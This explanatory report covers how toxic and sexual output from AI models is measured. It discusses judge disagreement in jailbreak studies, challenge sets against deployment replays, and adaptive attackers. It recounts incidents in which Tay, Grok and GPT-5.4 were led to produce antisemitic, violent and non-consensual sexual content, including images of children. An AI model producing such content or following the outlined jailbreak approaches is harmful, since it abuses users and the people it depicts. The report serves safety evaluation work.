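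A written policy can settle some of these disagreements, because raters who dislike swearing can still agree that a provider allows it. But no policy can define in advance exactly when a joke becomes demeaning, so a measured rate of toxic output always depends partly on whose judgment the tester used.

### Eight judges, the same replies

In red-teaming research, the choice of judge often replaces a definition of harm. Wan and colleagues searched the main language-technology and AI conferences in June 2025 and reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Of these, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Another 23 borrowed one from earlier work, and 18 left the matter to the judge. Classifiers were the most common judges, used in 39 papers, followed by language models in 35, refusal matching in 14 and people in 13. (Some papers used several.)

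The researchers then tested how much the judge matters. They used two methods to attack two older Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with all 520 AdvBench requests. One method, GCG, adds a machine-generated string of characters to the request, and the other changes the model's internal state so that it stops refusing. Eight judges from the reviewed papers rated all 2,080 replies: refusal matching, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions.

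The first author also labeled the 1,040 GCG replies by hand, following a guideline fixed in advance. By these labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3, or 48 requests in total. By the judges' labels, the attack's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

All eight judges agreed on 928 of the replies, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies labeled as successes. The table shows where four of the judges differed from the human labels.

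| Judge | Labeled successes missed (of 48) | Other replies counted as successes | Total successes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 7 | 27 | 68 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 65 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 58 |

OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 replies and the human labelers flagged 48, but only 13 replies are on both lists. The totals are close because its misses and false alarms roughly cancelled out. A judge can therefore produce a plausible success rate even when most of the replies it flags are false alarms. GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no answer agreed best with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81. OpenAI Moderation had the lowest kappa, 0.21.

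The choice of judge also affected which model appeared more vulnerable to the attack. The success rate was higher on Llama-2 (4.4%) than on Llama-3 (1.9%) according to the HarmBench classifier, but higher on Llama-3 (7.7%) than on Llama-2 (3.5%) according to OpenAI Moderation. The human labels showed no significant difference between the models, and under each of the other six judges their rates were within one percentage point of each other.

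The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 replies that the human label counted as harmful, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation, which reads the reply without the request, flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the human label counted as harmless. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, and were apparently flagged because of their subject.

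Some disagreements came from different definitions of harm, and neither side was clearly wrong. Asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it as violent, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues trace many such cases to the difference between judging whether the model did what the user asked and judging whether the result could hurt anyone. For toxic output these judgments often differ, because a model that writes a feeble insult on request has complied without doing much harm.

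The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if ratings of 3 and above counted, and 1.3% if only 5s did.

One person made the human labels, and another might have judged some outputs differently. AdvBench also covers crime and misinformation more than insults or sexual text, so the disagreement could be larger or smaller for toxic and explicit output. Large differences between attacks remained whichever judge was used. The internal-state attack was 58 to 91 percentage points more effective than GCG under all eight judges.

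### When success rates can be compared

Suppose one attack succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this difference shows the first attack is better only if two conditions hold. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each must estimate its quantity accurately (measurement validity). The researchers liken a study that breaks the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

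In a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, an attack that varied the model's sampling settings had a success rate of 89%, and GCG had 31%. But the first attack generated 392 replies to each request, and a classifier picked the most harmful one for the judge, while GCG got a single reply. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time. The published rates therefore don't show which attack is better.

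Chouldechova and colleagues tried the same approach without an attack. They sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with very random sampling, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, the best reached 88% on that model and most of the others less than 60%. The judges in the two studies were not identical, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak should at least have to do better than repeating the unaltered request.

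The requests may also be invalid. The 160 requests were meant to break AI companies' rules, but one in the adult content category asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. A helpful answer would not be explicit or break any reasonable rule. In some categories, including adult content, models "failed" on 80% to 94% of the requests without any jailbreak, and harmless questions like this one probably explain a good part of those failures.

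Using the same judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If a share h of a model's replies is truly harmful, and the judge catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share w of the rest, then on average:

reported rate = c × h + w × (1 − h)

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe models and still make one look much worse. Suppose half of each model's replies are harmful and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's replies. If it flags 76% of the first model's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, it flags 46% of that model's replies overall. If it flags 90% of the second model's harmful replies and 30% of its harmless ones, it flags 60% overall.

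A judge's error rate can differ between models, which can distort safety comparisons. In Wan and colleagues' results, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 attacks labeled successful against Llama-3 but only five of the 22 against Llama-2, which made Llama-3 look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues report that two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend that researchers report a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

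None of this applies to red-teaming done only to find failures to fix, because one abusive reply proves that a model can produce abuse, whatever the success rate.

### Counting rare failures

Judge errors distort results most when toxic replies are rare, as they are in ordinary use. Suppose a model writes a million replies and 500 of them (0.05%) are toxic, which is close to OpenAI's estimate for harassment by GPT-5.5. If the judge catches 90% of the toxic replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will flag 450 toxic replies and about 1,000 that are not toxic.

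Suppose a classifier checks one million replies, 500 of them toxic. If it catches 90% of the toxic replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it flags 450 toxic replies and about 1,000 harmless ones. Only 31% of its flags are correct, and the reported prevalence is 0.145%, nearly three times the true figure of 0.05%.

The same judge would do well on a challenge set of hard prompts. If 18% of the replies were toxic, more than 99% of its flags would be correct, and it would report a toxicity rate of 16.3%, slightly below the true rate. A tester who checked the judge only on hard prompts would have no reason to expect it to do worse in ordinary use.

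False alarms can also hide progress. If the developer cut the number of toxic replies from 500 to 250, the judge would flag 225 of those and still flag about 1,000 harmless ones. The reported rate would fall by only 15%, although the true rate had halved.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

h = (reported rate − w) / (c − w)

Here the formula gives (0.145% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.05%, which is the correct prevalence. But the correction works only if w is known very precisely. If the judge actually flagged 0.05% of harmless replies and the tester assumed 0.1%, the formula would give a prevalence below zero. Checking the judge on 10,000 harmless replies wouldn't measure w precisely enough, because a judge with a true rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag ten of them on average and could easily flag as few as five or as many as 15.

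Having people read all 1,450 flagged replies and discard the false alarms is more practical. That would leave 450 toxic replies and an estimate of 0.045%, which is only slightly too low. Finding the 50 toxic replies that the judge missed is much harder. They make up about one in 20,000 of the unflagged replies, so a random sample of a few thousand would probably contain none. The reviewers would also disagree about some of the 450.

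## How often current models fail

Published failure rates for current models range from a few thousandths of a percent to about 30%, depending mostly on whether testers use a challenge set, replay ordinary conversations or attack the model repeatedly. OpenAI reports results for all three kinds of test, so most of the detailed evidence concerns its own models, and the company has an interest in favorable results.

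### Conversations chosen because models fail on them

OpenAI built its current challenge set, the Production Benchmarks, after its models scored almost perfectly on its older tests. It drew the conversations from real use and focused on cases where its existing models gave poor replies. The table gives safe completion rates for Thinking and Instant models, measured without the product's filters. Thinking models, which include GPT-5.5, reason at length before they answer, while Instant models answer quickly.

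| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.904 | 0.827 |
| Harassment | 0.790 | 0.822 | counted under hate | counted under hate |
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.857 | 0.806 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.966 | 0.941 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| Gore | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.867 | 0.703 |

GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant in every category. The failure rate rose from 13.3% to 29.7% on gore and from 14.3% to 19.4% on sexual content, the only two changes OpenAI found statistically significant. OpenAI added a filter for graphic erotica that should keep some of the sexual replies from reaching users. For gore, OpenAI mentions extra protection only for users it believes are under 18.

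To judge statistical significance, OpenAI gave both models the same prompts and looked at those where one model passed and the other failed. If the models were equally safe, either would be equally likely to be the one that passed. Suppose only the old model passed on 14 prompts and only the new one passed on 4. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would happen about 39% of the time.

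This helps explain why the 7.7-point fall on hate was not significant while the 5.1-point fall on sexual content was. OpenAI may have had fewer hate prompts, or the two models may have disagreed on more of them in both directions. The report doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't check.

Comparing each model only with the previous one can also miss a slow decline. On sexual content involving minors, four successive Instant models scored 0.924, 0.908, 0.845 and 0.810, so the failure rate rose from 7.6% to 19.0%. The drop from the third model to the fourth was not statistically significant, but the drop from the first to the fourth might be.

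GPT-5.5's hate score fell because permitted translations were mistakenly counted against it. OpenAI doesn't mention translations in its report on GPT-5.5 Instant, published 11 days later, so it's unclear whether the same mistake lowered that model's score.

A model's score can also change from one report to the next. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.979 on hate and 0.991 on sexual content involving minors. In an OpenAI report seven weeks later, it scored 0.927 and 0.948. OpenAI explains that it retests the latest version of each older model and that results vary somewhat. A gap of 0.04 or 0.05 between two models in different reports is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

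OpenAI's tests with images suggest how much the choice of prompts affects the results. When requests for disallowed content combined pictures with text, GPT-5.5 replied safely to 98.1% of the hateful requests and 98.7% of the erotic ones. OpenAI apparently didn't select these requests on the basis of earlier models' failures.

Later models seem to have improved. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the challenge set, and better on all six tests of the stricter rules for users under 18, including those on sexual content and gore. OpenAI ran those six tests with its protections for teenagers switched on and used some of its hardest examples, so the results don't show how often teenagers see such material.

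### Comparing companies

Other companies' figures can't be compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 replied harmlessly to 96.34% of harmful requests, but it used its own prompts and judged the replies by its own rules, which forbid sex scenes that OpenAI may allow. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives automated safety results as changes from an earlier Gemini model, so readers can see whether failures became more common but not how common they are.

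A failure rate measured on one version of a model may not apply to another, even when both come from the same company. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards for high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, created a benchmark called AILuminate to test different companies' models on the same prompts. Version 1.0, from December 2024, covered 12 kinds of hazard, including hate and sexual content, and kept 12,000 prompts secret so that developers couldn't train on them. Its top grade required that fewer than 0.1% of replies break the benchmark's rules. Most of the other grades compared a model with a reference system. A model graded "Good", for example, could fail up to 1.5 times as often as the reference. The consortium's members include companies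 whose models it grades, which gives them an interest in how the benchmark defines failure. The 2024 results are also weak evidence about models released two years later.

The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open models in 2025 and reported that users could easily get such models to produce antisemitic or dangerous material. Anyone can download these models and run them without a company's filters, so a failure of the model itself matters more. The League has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, and it chose prompts to expose weaknesses. Some prompts were requests for practical help with violence, so the results don't give a rate for toxic output alone.

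### Replaying ordinary conversations

Challenge sets can't show how many users receive toxic or explicit output. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how the company estimates this by replaying real conversations with a new model. The researchers remove identifying details and randomly choose which user message the new model will answer.

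GPT-5.5's failure rate of 17.8% on the harassment challenge set is about 320 times OpenAI's estimate of 0.056% for ordinary use, but both figures can be right. Suppose a share q of ordinary messages is as difficult as those in the challenge set, and the model never fails on the rest. Then:

0.056% = q × 17.8%

This makes q at most about 0.31%, so the challenge set represents no more than about one in 320 messages in ordinary use. If the model also fails on some easier messages, q is smaller.

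A rate of 0.056% would still mean about 5,600 failures in ten million replies, before the product's other safeguards. Williams and colleagues define harassment as abusive, hostile or threatening content aimed at a person or group, unless it falls under hate. That includes a cruel message that a user asked the model to write to his ex-girlfriend, so the 0.056% doesn't measure how often GPT-5.5 abuses the user.

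Williams and colleagues report more complete figures for GPT-5.4 Thinking. They replayed conversations from GPT-5.2 to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would fail, then used the same judge on about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from March 2026. The table lists the forecasts and measured rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Failures on the challenge set | Forecast for ordinary use | Measured in ordinary use |
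|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Gore | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 7.9 | 12.3 |

The measured rates add up to 239 per 100,000, so the judge found toxic or explicit output that broke these rules in at most 0.24% of replies, and in fewer if some replies broke more than one rule.

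The challenge set is a poor guide to which failures are most common in everyday use. GPT-5.4 failed on harassment three times as often as on sexual content in the challenge set, but in everyday use it produced disallowed sexual content more often than harassment. Gore was rarer still, at one reply in 7,300, although the model failed on about a sixth of the challenge set's gore conversations.

This is probably because users ask for sexual content more often. By the same calculation as for GPT-5.5, sexual-content messages as difficult as those in the challenge set could make up at most 1.6% of ordinary use, and gore messages at most 0.08%. A developer that set its priorities by challenge-set scores would start with harassment and gore and leave sexual content, the most common failure, until later.

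### How accurate the forecasts are

All five forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low. The measured rate was 1.7 times the forecast for harassment, about 1.6 times for hate and for sexual content involving minors, and 1.2 times for the other two. If OpenAI's harassment estimate for GPT-5.5 were too low by the same factor, the true rate would be about 0.1% instead of 0.056%.

In its March report, OpenAI said that the real rates should be lower than its estimates because the replay leaves out the product's other safeguards. But its estimate of GPT-5.4's rate for disallowed sexual content was about 47 per 100,000, less than half of what Williams and colleagues later measured. Part of this gap may come from a change in measurement, since the March report put GPT-5.2's rate in ordinary use at about 60 per 100,000, while Williams and colleagues put it at 89.

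After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues improved the replay software and made new forecasts before they looked at the measured rates. The table shows these forecasts instead of the ones from March. The largest errors, mostly for misbehavior other than toxic output, came more from differences between the replay and the live product than from changes in what users asked. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases and many kinds of misbehavior. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or about 7.

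The replay is better at predicting whether a rate will rise or fall. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the challenge set in 7, about as many as guessing would get right. Both predicted that the rate of sexual content would fall in GPT-5.2, but the rate in use rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

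Overall, the replay estimated GPT-5.4's exact rates no better than assuming they hadn't changed since GPT-5.2. In six of nine categories, it did better than estimates based on the challenge set. But Williams and colleagues corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the results, so they don't treat this comparison as a confirmed finding.

### Rates in use have risen

Williams and colleagues also measured earlier models in ordinary use. The rates are again per 100,000 replies.

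| Category | GPT-5 (Aug–Nov 2025) | GPT-5.1 (Nov–Dec 2025) | GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025–Jan 2026) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Gore | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |

All five rates were higher for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5. The rate for hate more than tripled, even though failures on the hate challenge set fell by half, from 11.7% to 5.7%, so the challenge set alone would have been misleading.

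The rates could have risen because the models changed or because the users did. In the replay, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 reply to the same conversations, and the rate of hate was 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Because the conversations were the same, at least some of the rise in hate seems to come from the model.

In the replay, GPT-5.4 wrote slightly less sexual content than GPT-5.2 (92.1 against 100.3), but the rate in actual use went up. Users may have started asking for it more, though the replay is not accurate enough to be sure.

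Some of these rates are based on very few replies. GPT-5's rate for sexual content involving minors, 2.4 per 100,000 in about 200,000 conversations, comes from around five replies, and GPT-5.4's comes from about 86. Rates also varied considerably while a single model was in use, often by more than between successive models. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

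Judge errors can also distort these rates. Williams and colleagues used judges that OpenAI had validated for its safety reports. But a judge that wrongly flagged 0.02% of harmless replies would add 20 failures per 100,000, about half of GPT-5.4's measured rate for hate. If the judge makes the same mistakes with every model, this would inflate all the rates without creating a false rise between models.

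These measurements also end in March 2026, and OpenAI has released several models since then, including those described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A rate measured for GPT-5.4 is good evidence about that model but only a rough guide to its successors.

### Conversations the rates leave out

OpenAI analyzes conversations only from ChatGPT users who let it use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts and other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. People who want erotica or racist jokes have more reason than most to use temporary chats, so the measured rates may be too low for ChatGPT as a whole. The rates may be even less reliable for companion apps built on the same models, where users often want romance or sex.

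The study also covers only Thinking models. GPT-5.5 Instant had lower challenge-set scores than GPT-5.5 on hate, gore and both kinds of sexual content, so it could well produce such content more often in ordinary use. But challenge-set scores have predicted rates in ordinary use poorly, and OpenAI may not have tested both models on the same prompts.

Very rare failures are hard to measure even with a perfect judge. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. For toxic output, a failure that rare could be the extreme case that makes the news, such as a model threatening a user who asked for homework help.

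Williams and colleagues suggest that future tests could look harder where failures are likely and then correct for it. Suppose 1% of conversations are heated, and a tester draws 50,000 replies from those and 50,000 from the rest. If 100 of the heated replies are abusive (0.2%) and one of the calm ones is (0.002%), the overall rate is:

0.01 × 0.2% + 0.99 × 0.002% ≈ 0.004%

An ordinary random sample of 100,000 replies would contain about four abusive ones. The targeted sample contains 101, which gives a much better idea of what goes wrong. It is less helpful for estimating the overall rate, because half of the total depends on one calm reply.

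### Public chat logs

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones, such as those in WildChat. This dataset contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether WildChat, a public dataset, could be used instead of private data to estimate failure rates. The two OpenAI researchers had five of the company's models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were wrong by a factor of about three or less on average. Across all five models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11.

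That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to show whether the rate of hateful output doubled between two releases. The estimates were much less accurate for misbehavior involving tools, such as lying about search results, so toxic and explicit output is probably among the easier failures to estimate this way.

WildChat conversations are also short. About two-thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Since one offensive reply tends to lead to another, a collection of short chats may miss some of the worst cases.

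Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models. Replacing it with an older OpenAI model, o3, hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could share that bias. The judge counted any behavior it considered misaligned, so the ranking doesn't show which model is least toxic. With 10,000 prompts per model, a toxicity rate of 0.05% would produce only five toxic replies, too few to compare models on toxicity alone.

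The original chat logs contained far more toxic text than the replays. Wenting Zhao and colleagues (2024), who collected WildChat, found that 10.5% of the users' messages and 6.6% of the chatbot's replies triggered at least one of two automated detectors. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) describes another million conversations, held with 25 models on public demonstration sites. OpenAI's moderation service flagged about 5% of those conversations.

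These percentages are many times GPT-5.4's 0.24%, but they come from older models, some with much weaker safety training. Visitors could also use the sites without an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test the models' limits. The detectors flagged sexual or hostile text whether or not it broke a provider's rules. The logs are evidence of what people tried in 2023 and 2024, but they don't give a failure rate for any current model.

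### Attackers who keep trying

Some ChatGPT users are trying to break the model, so the ordinary-use rates include their successes. But a replay generates only one new reply, so if the new model refuses a request that the old one accepted, the replay can't show what the user would have tried next.

OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers covers such persistence, because a model passes only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget. For a budget of n independent attempts, each with probability pᵢ of success in scenario i, the repeated-tries formula becomes:

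success rate = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Measuring an attacker's success over many attempts can help show whether a model has a few serious weaknesses or many small ones, which the success rate for one attempt can't. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success in one scenario out of ten and a 0.1% chance in the others. The attacker succeeds in about 2% of scenarios with one attempt, 10% with ten and 19% with 100. If the success rate for one attempt were the same but every scenario were equally risky, the attacker would succeed in 19% of scenarios with ten attempts and 88% with 100.

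A large budget also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies, a model that never gives a harmful reply will appear to fail 39% of the time with a budget of 100 attempts. OpenAI warns that results vary more at high budgets because both the judge and the model have to get every attempt right. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse on this test than GPT-5.3 Instant, but OpenAI was still revising the test and called the results "directional rather than definitive".

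GPT-6 Astra resisted these attackers better than earlier models. OpenAI hadn't used them in Astra's training, and they differ considerably from the attackers it had used, so the improvement seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks. Astra also did well on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by attackers such as GPT-Red. Part of its advantage over older models on that set arises because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat past GPT models.

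Little of this evidence concerns toxic or explicit output. The fixed prompts cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, but not hate or sexual content. In the test with adaptive attackers, the judge scores a reply by whether it could meaningfully help with a harmful request. This criterion works for instructions to build a weapon, but a racist insult or a graphic sex scene may not give anyone practical help. A model could therefore do well on the test and still produce toxic or explicit content for a persistent user.

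## How severe the failures have been

A failure rate gives every disallowed reply the same weight, whether the model called a user's essay lazy or threatened to kill the user. To compare the harm that two models do, testers also need to know how bad each reply was, who received it, how many people saw it and whether anyone could undo the harm.

### Grading severity

Some scales grade only the content. Microsoft's content filter for AI products rates hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. British investigators sort sexual images of children into three categories, from A, which covers the most serious acts, to C. Even Category C material is grave. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* describes a site where users could simulate sexual scenarios with chatbot characters, some of whom looked as young as seven. In the summer of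 2025, the foundation acted on 17 reports of AI-made abuse images from that site, and 94% of them were Category C.

The harm that content does depends partly on who sees it and how far it spreads. A sexual message is worse for a twelve-year-old than for an adult who asked for it. A degrading story about a teacher does more damage on a public website than in a private chat, and deleting it helps little once strangers have saved copies.

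In *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, sets out a scale that combines a harm's consequence with its likelihood. The table gives the scale's ratings at the lowest and highest of its five likelihood levels.

| Consequence of the harm | Rating if it is unlikely | Rating if it is expected |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minimal | Low |
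| Limited | Minimal | Moderate |
| Considerable | Low | High |
| Significant | Moderate | Unacceptable |
| Severe | High | Unacceptable |

A model's failure rate does not measure how severe its failures are. Suppose two models each write a million replies. The first produces a thousand mild insults, such as telling a student that his essay is lazy. The second produces one sexual exchange with a child, which counts as a single failure. Almost everyone would rather release the first model, even though its failure rate of 0.1% is a thousand times the second's 0.0001%.

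Adding up severity scores ranks the sexual exchange as worse than the 1,000 mild insults only if the scores are far enough apart. On a scale from 1 to 5, the insults would score 1 each, for a total of 1,000, and the exchange would score 5. The exchange would need a score above 1,000 to outweigh the insults, and any finite score would be too low for someone who thinks that no number of mild insults could be as bad.

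Common Sense Media avoids the problem by not adding or averaging. If the insults count as negligible, they rate no worse than Low, even when users can expect them. A severe harm rates High even if it is unlikely, and Unacceptable if it is any more likely. The reviewers also consider how many children use a product, because a failure rate that is tolerable in a niche app can affect many children in a popular one. But the scale doesn't give numbers for words such as "unlikely", so two reviewers could rate the same failure differently.

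### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, for Americans aged 18 to 24, and took it offline about 16 hours later. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, including some that praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust or abused feminists. Microsoft did not say how many were offensive or how many people had read them.

Users had discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to. Many of the worst tweets were repetitions, but others were Tay's own replies. Two days later Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, apologized and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a specific weakness. He said Microsoft had tested Tay with different groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked this attack.

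Determined users caused most of Tay's failure, though Microsoft had given them a bot that published what they typed. Testers told to make Tay say something racist would probably have tried typing it themselves within minutes. A week later, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on, and it posted about taking drugs in front of the police before the company shut it down again.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

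On July 8, 2025, Grok's public account on X praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. It also wrote graphic descriptions of the rape of Will Stancil, a policy researcher in Minnesota, after other users asked for them. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text, but screenshots kept circulating. When xAI later explained the incident, it did not say how many posts there had been or how many people had seen them.

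xAI said that an update to the software around the model had been active for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. According to the company, the model itself had not changed.

The instructions were therefore the immediate cause, but a model with stronger safety training might have matched the tone of an angry post without praising Hitler. The instruction to match tone also reinforced language models' existing tendency to answer abuse with abuse.

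Testing the model with the new instructions on a few hundred hostile threads from X would very probably have caught this failure. Testing the model alone would have missed it, because the update did not change the model.

The official response was modest. A Turkish court restricted access to some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan rather than for antisemitism. Poland's digital minister said he would ask the European Commission to investigate. The antisemitic posts do not seem to have led to any penalty.

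### Grok's sexualized images of real people

In late December 2025, X users found that a short request could make Grok undress people in photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. Two groups estimated the number of these images.

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. These posts were made over nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. It counted 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualized, and from this estimated that about three million of the period's 4.6 million images were sexualized.

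The CCDH also estimated that 23,338 of the images showed children. It extrapolated this figure from only about 101 images in the sample, so the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone. Mistakes in judging age add further uncertainty.

A smaller study by the research group AI Forensics, covering the last week of December, also found that such images were common. Computer Weekly reports that the study drew on 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok and that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire".

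The three million images varied in seriousness. The CCDH counted images showing sexual positions, bodily fluids or revealing clothes, including swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. A picture of a woman in a bikini would count even if she had requested it herself. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* reports that the CCDH did not look at the original photos or the requests and did not determine consent. An incident summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) still calls all three million non-consensual, which goes further than the evidence.

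X removed the images slowly and incompletely. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. One was an altered version of a selfie that a child had taken before school. After X took a post down, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it.

X restricted the image feature to paying users on January 8 and 9 and said on January 15 that it had blocked the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Reuters later found that Grok would still sexualize people who the user said had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

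The dispute over the cause went to court in November 2026, when Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which owns both X and the company that makes Grok. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) quotes Virginia's claim that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", meant to attract users. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* adds the consumer complaint that X falsely assured Virginians their images would be safe on the platform. SpaceX replied that users had deliberately broken its terms and worked aggressively to get around its safeguards, according to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026).

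A better explanation than SpaceX's is that a product decision made abuse easy and a very large number of users then took advantage of it. SpaceX's explanation probably fits some users, but it doesn't easily account for 190 sexualized images a minute, many of them made with a few words. Elon Musk, who controls the company, reposted some of the early bikini pictures.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of the three annual risk assessments X has produced under EU law mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to internal documents described by the Washington Post, the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three people for most of 2025.

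Testers could have found this failure with ordinary requests and no jailbreak. In August 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project and others had already warned that xAI's image tools could easily be used to undress people in images.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, but official inquiries have been slow to reach conclusions. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, opened an investigation on January 12. By October it had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X. X fixed this problem, which was unrelated to the reports about Grok. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the investigation now focuses on illegal content, on which Ofcom has made no finding yet. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved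 in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect.

In a still more serious allegation, a survivor of child sexual abuse claimed in a lawsuit in September 2026 that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). Musk has denied knowing of any naked images of minors made by Grok.

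### Violent images from GPT-5.4

OpenAI's image safeguards also failed in 2026. Mindgard, a British AI security company, found a simple prompt that led ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, to generate sexualized images and scenes of graphic violence, according to a June BBC report carried by Capital FM, *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

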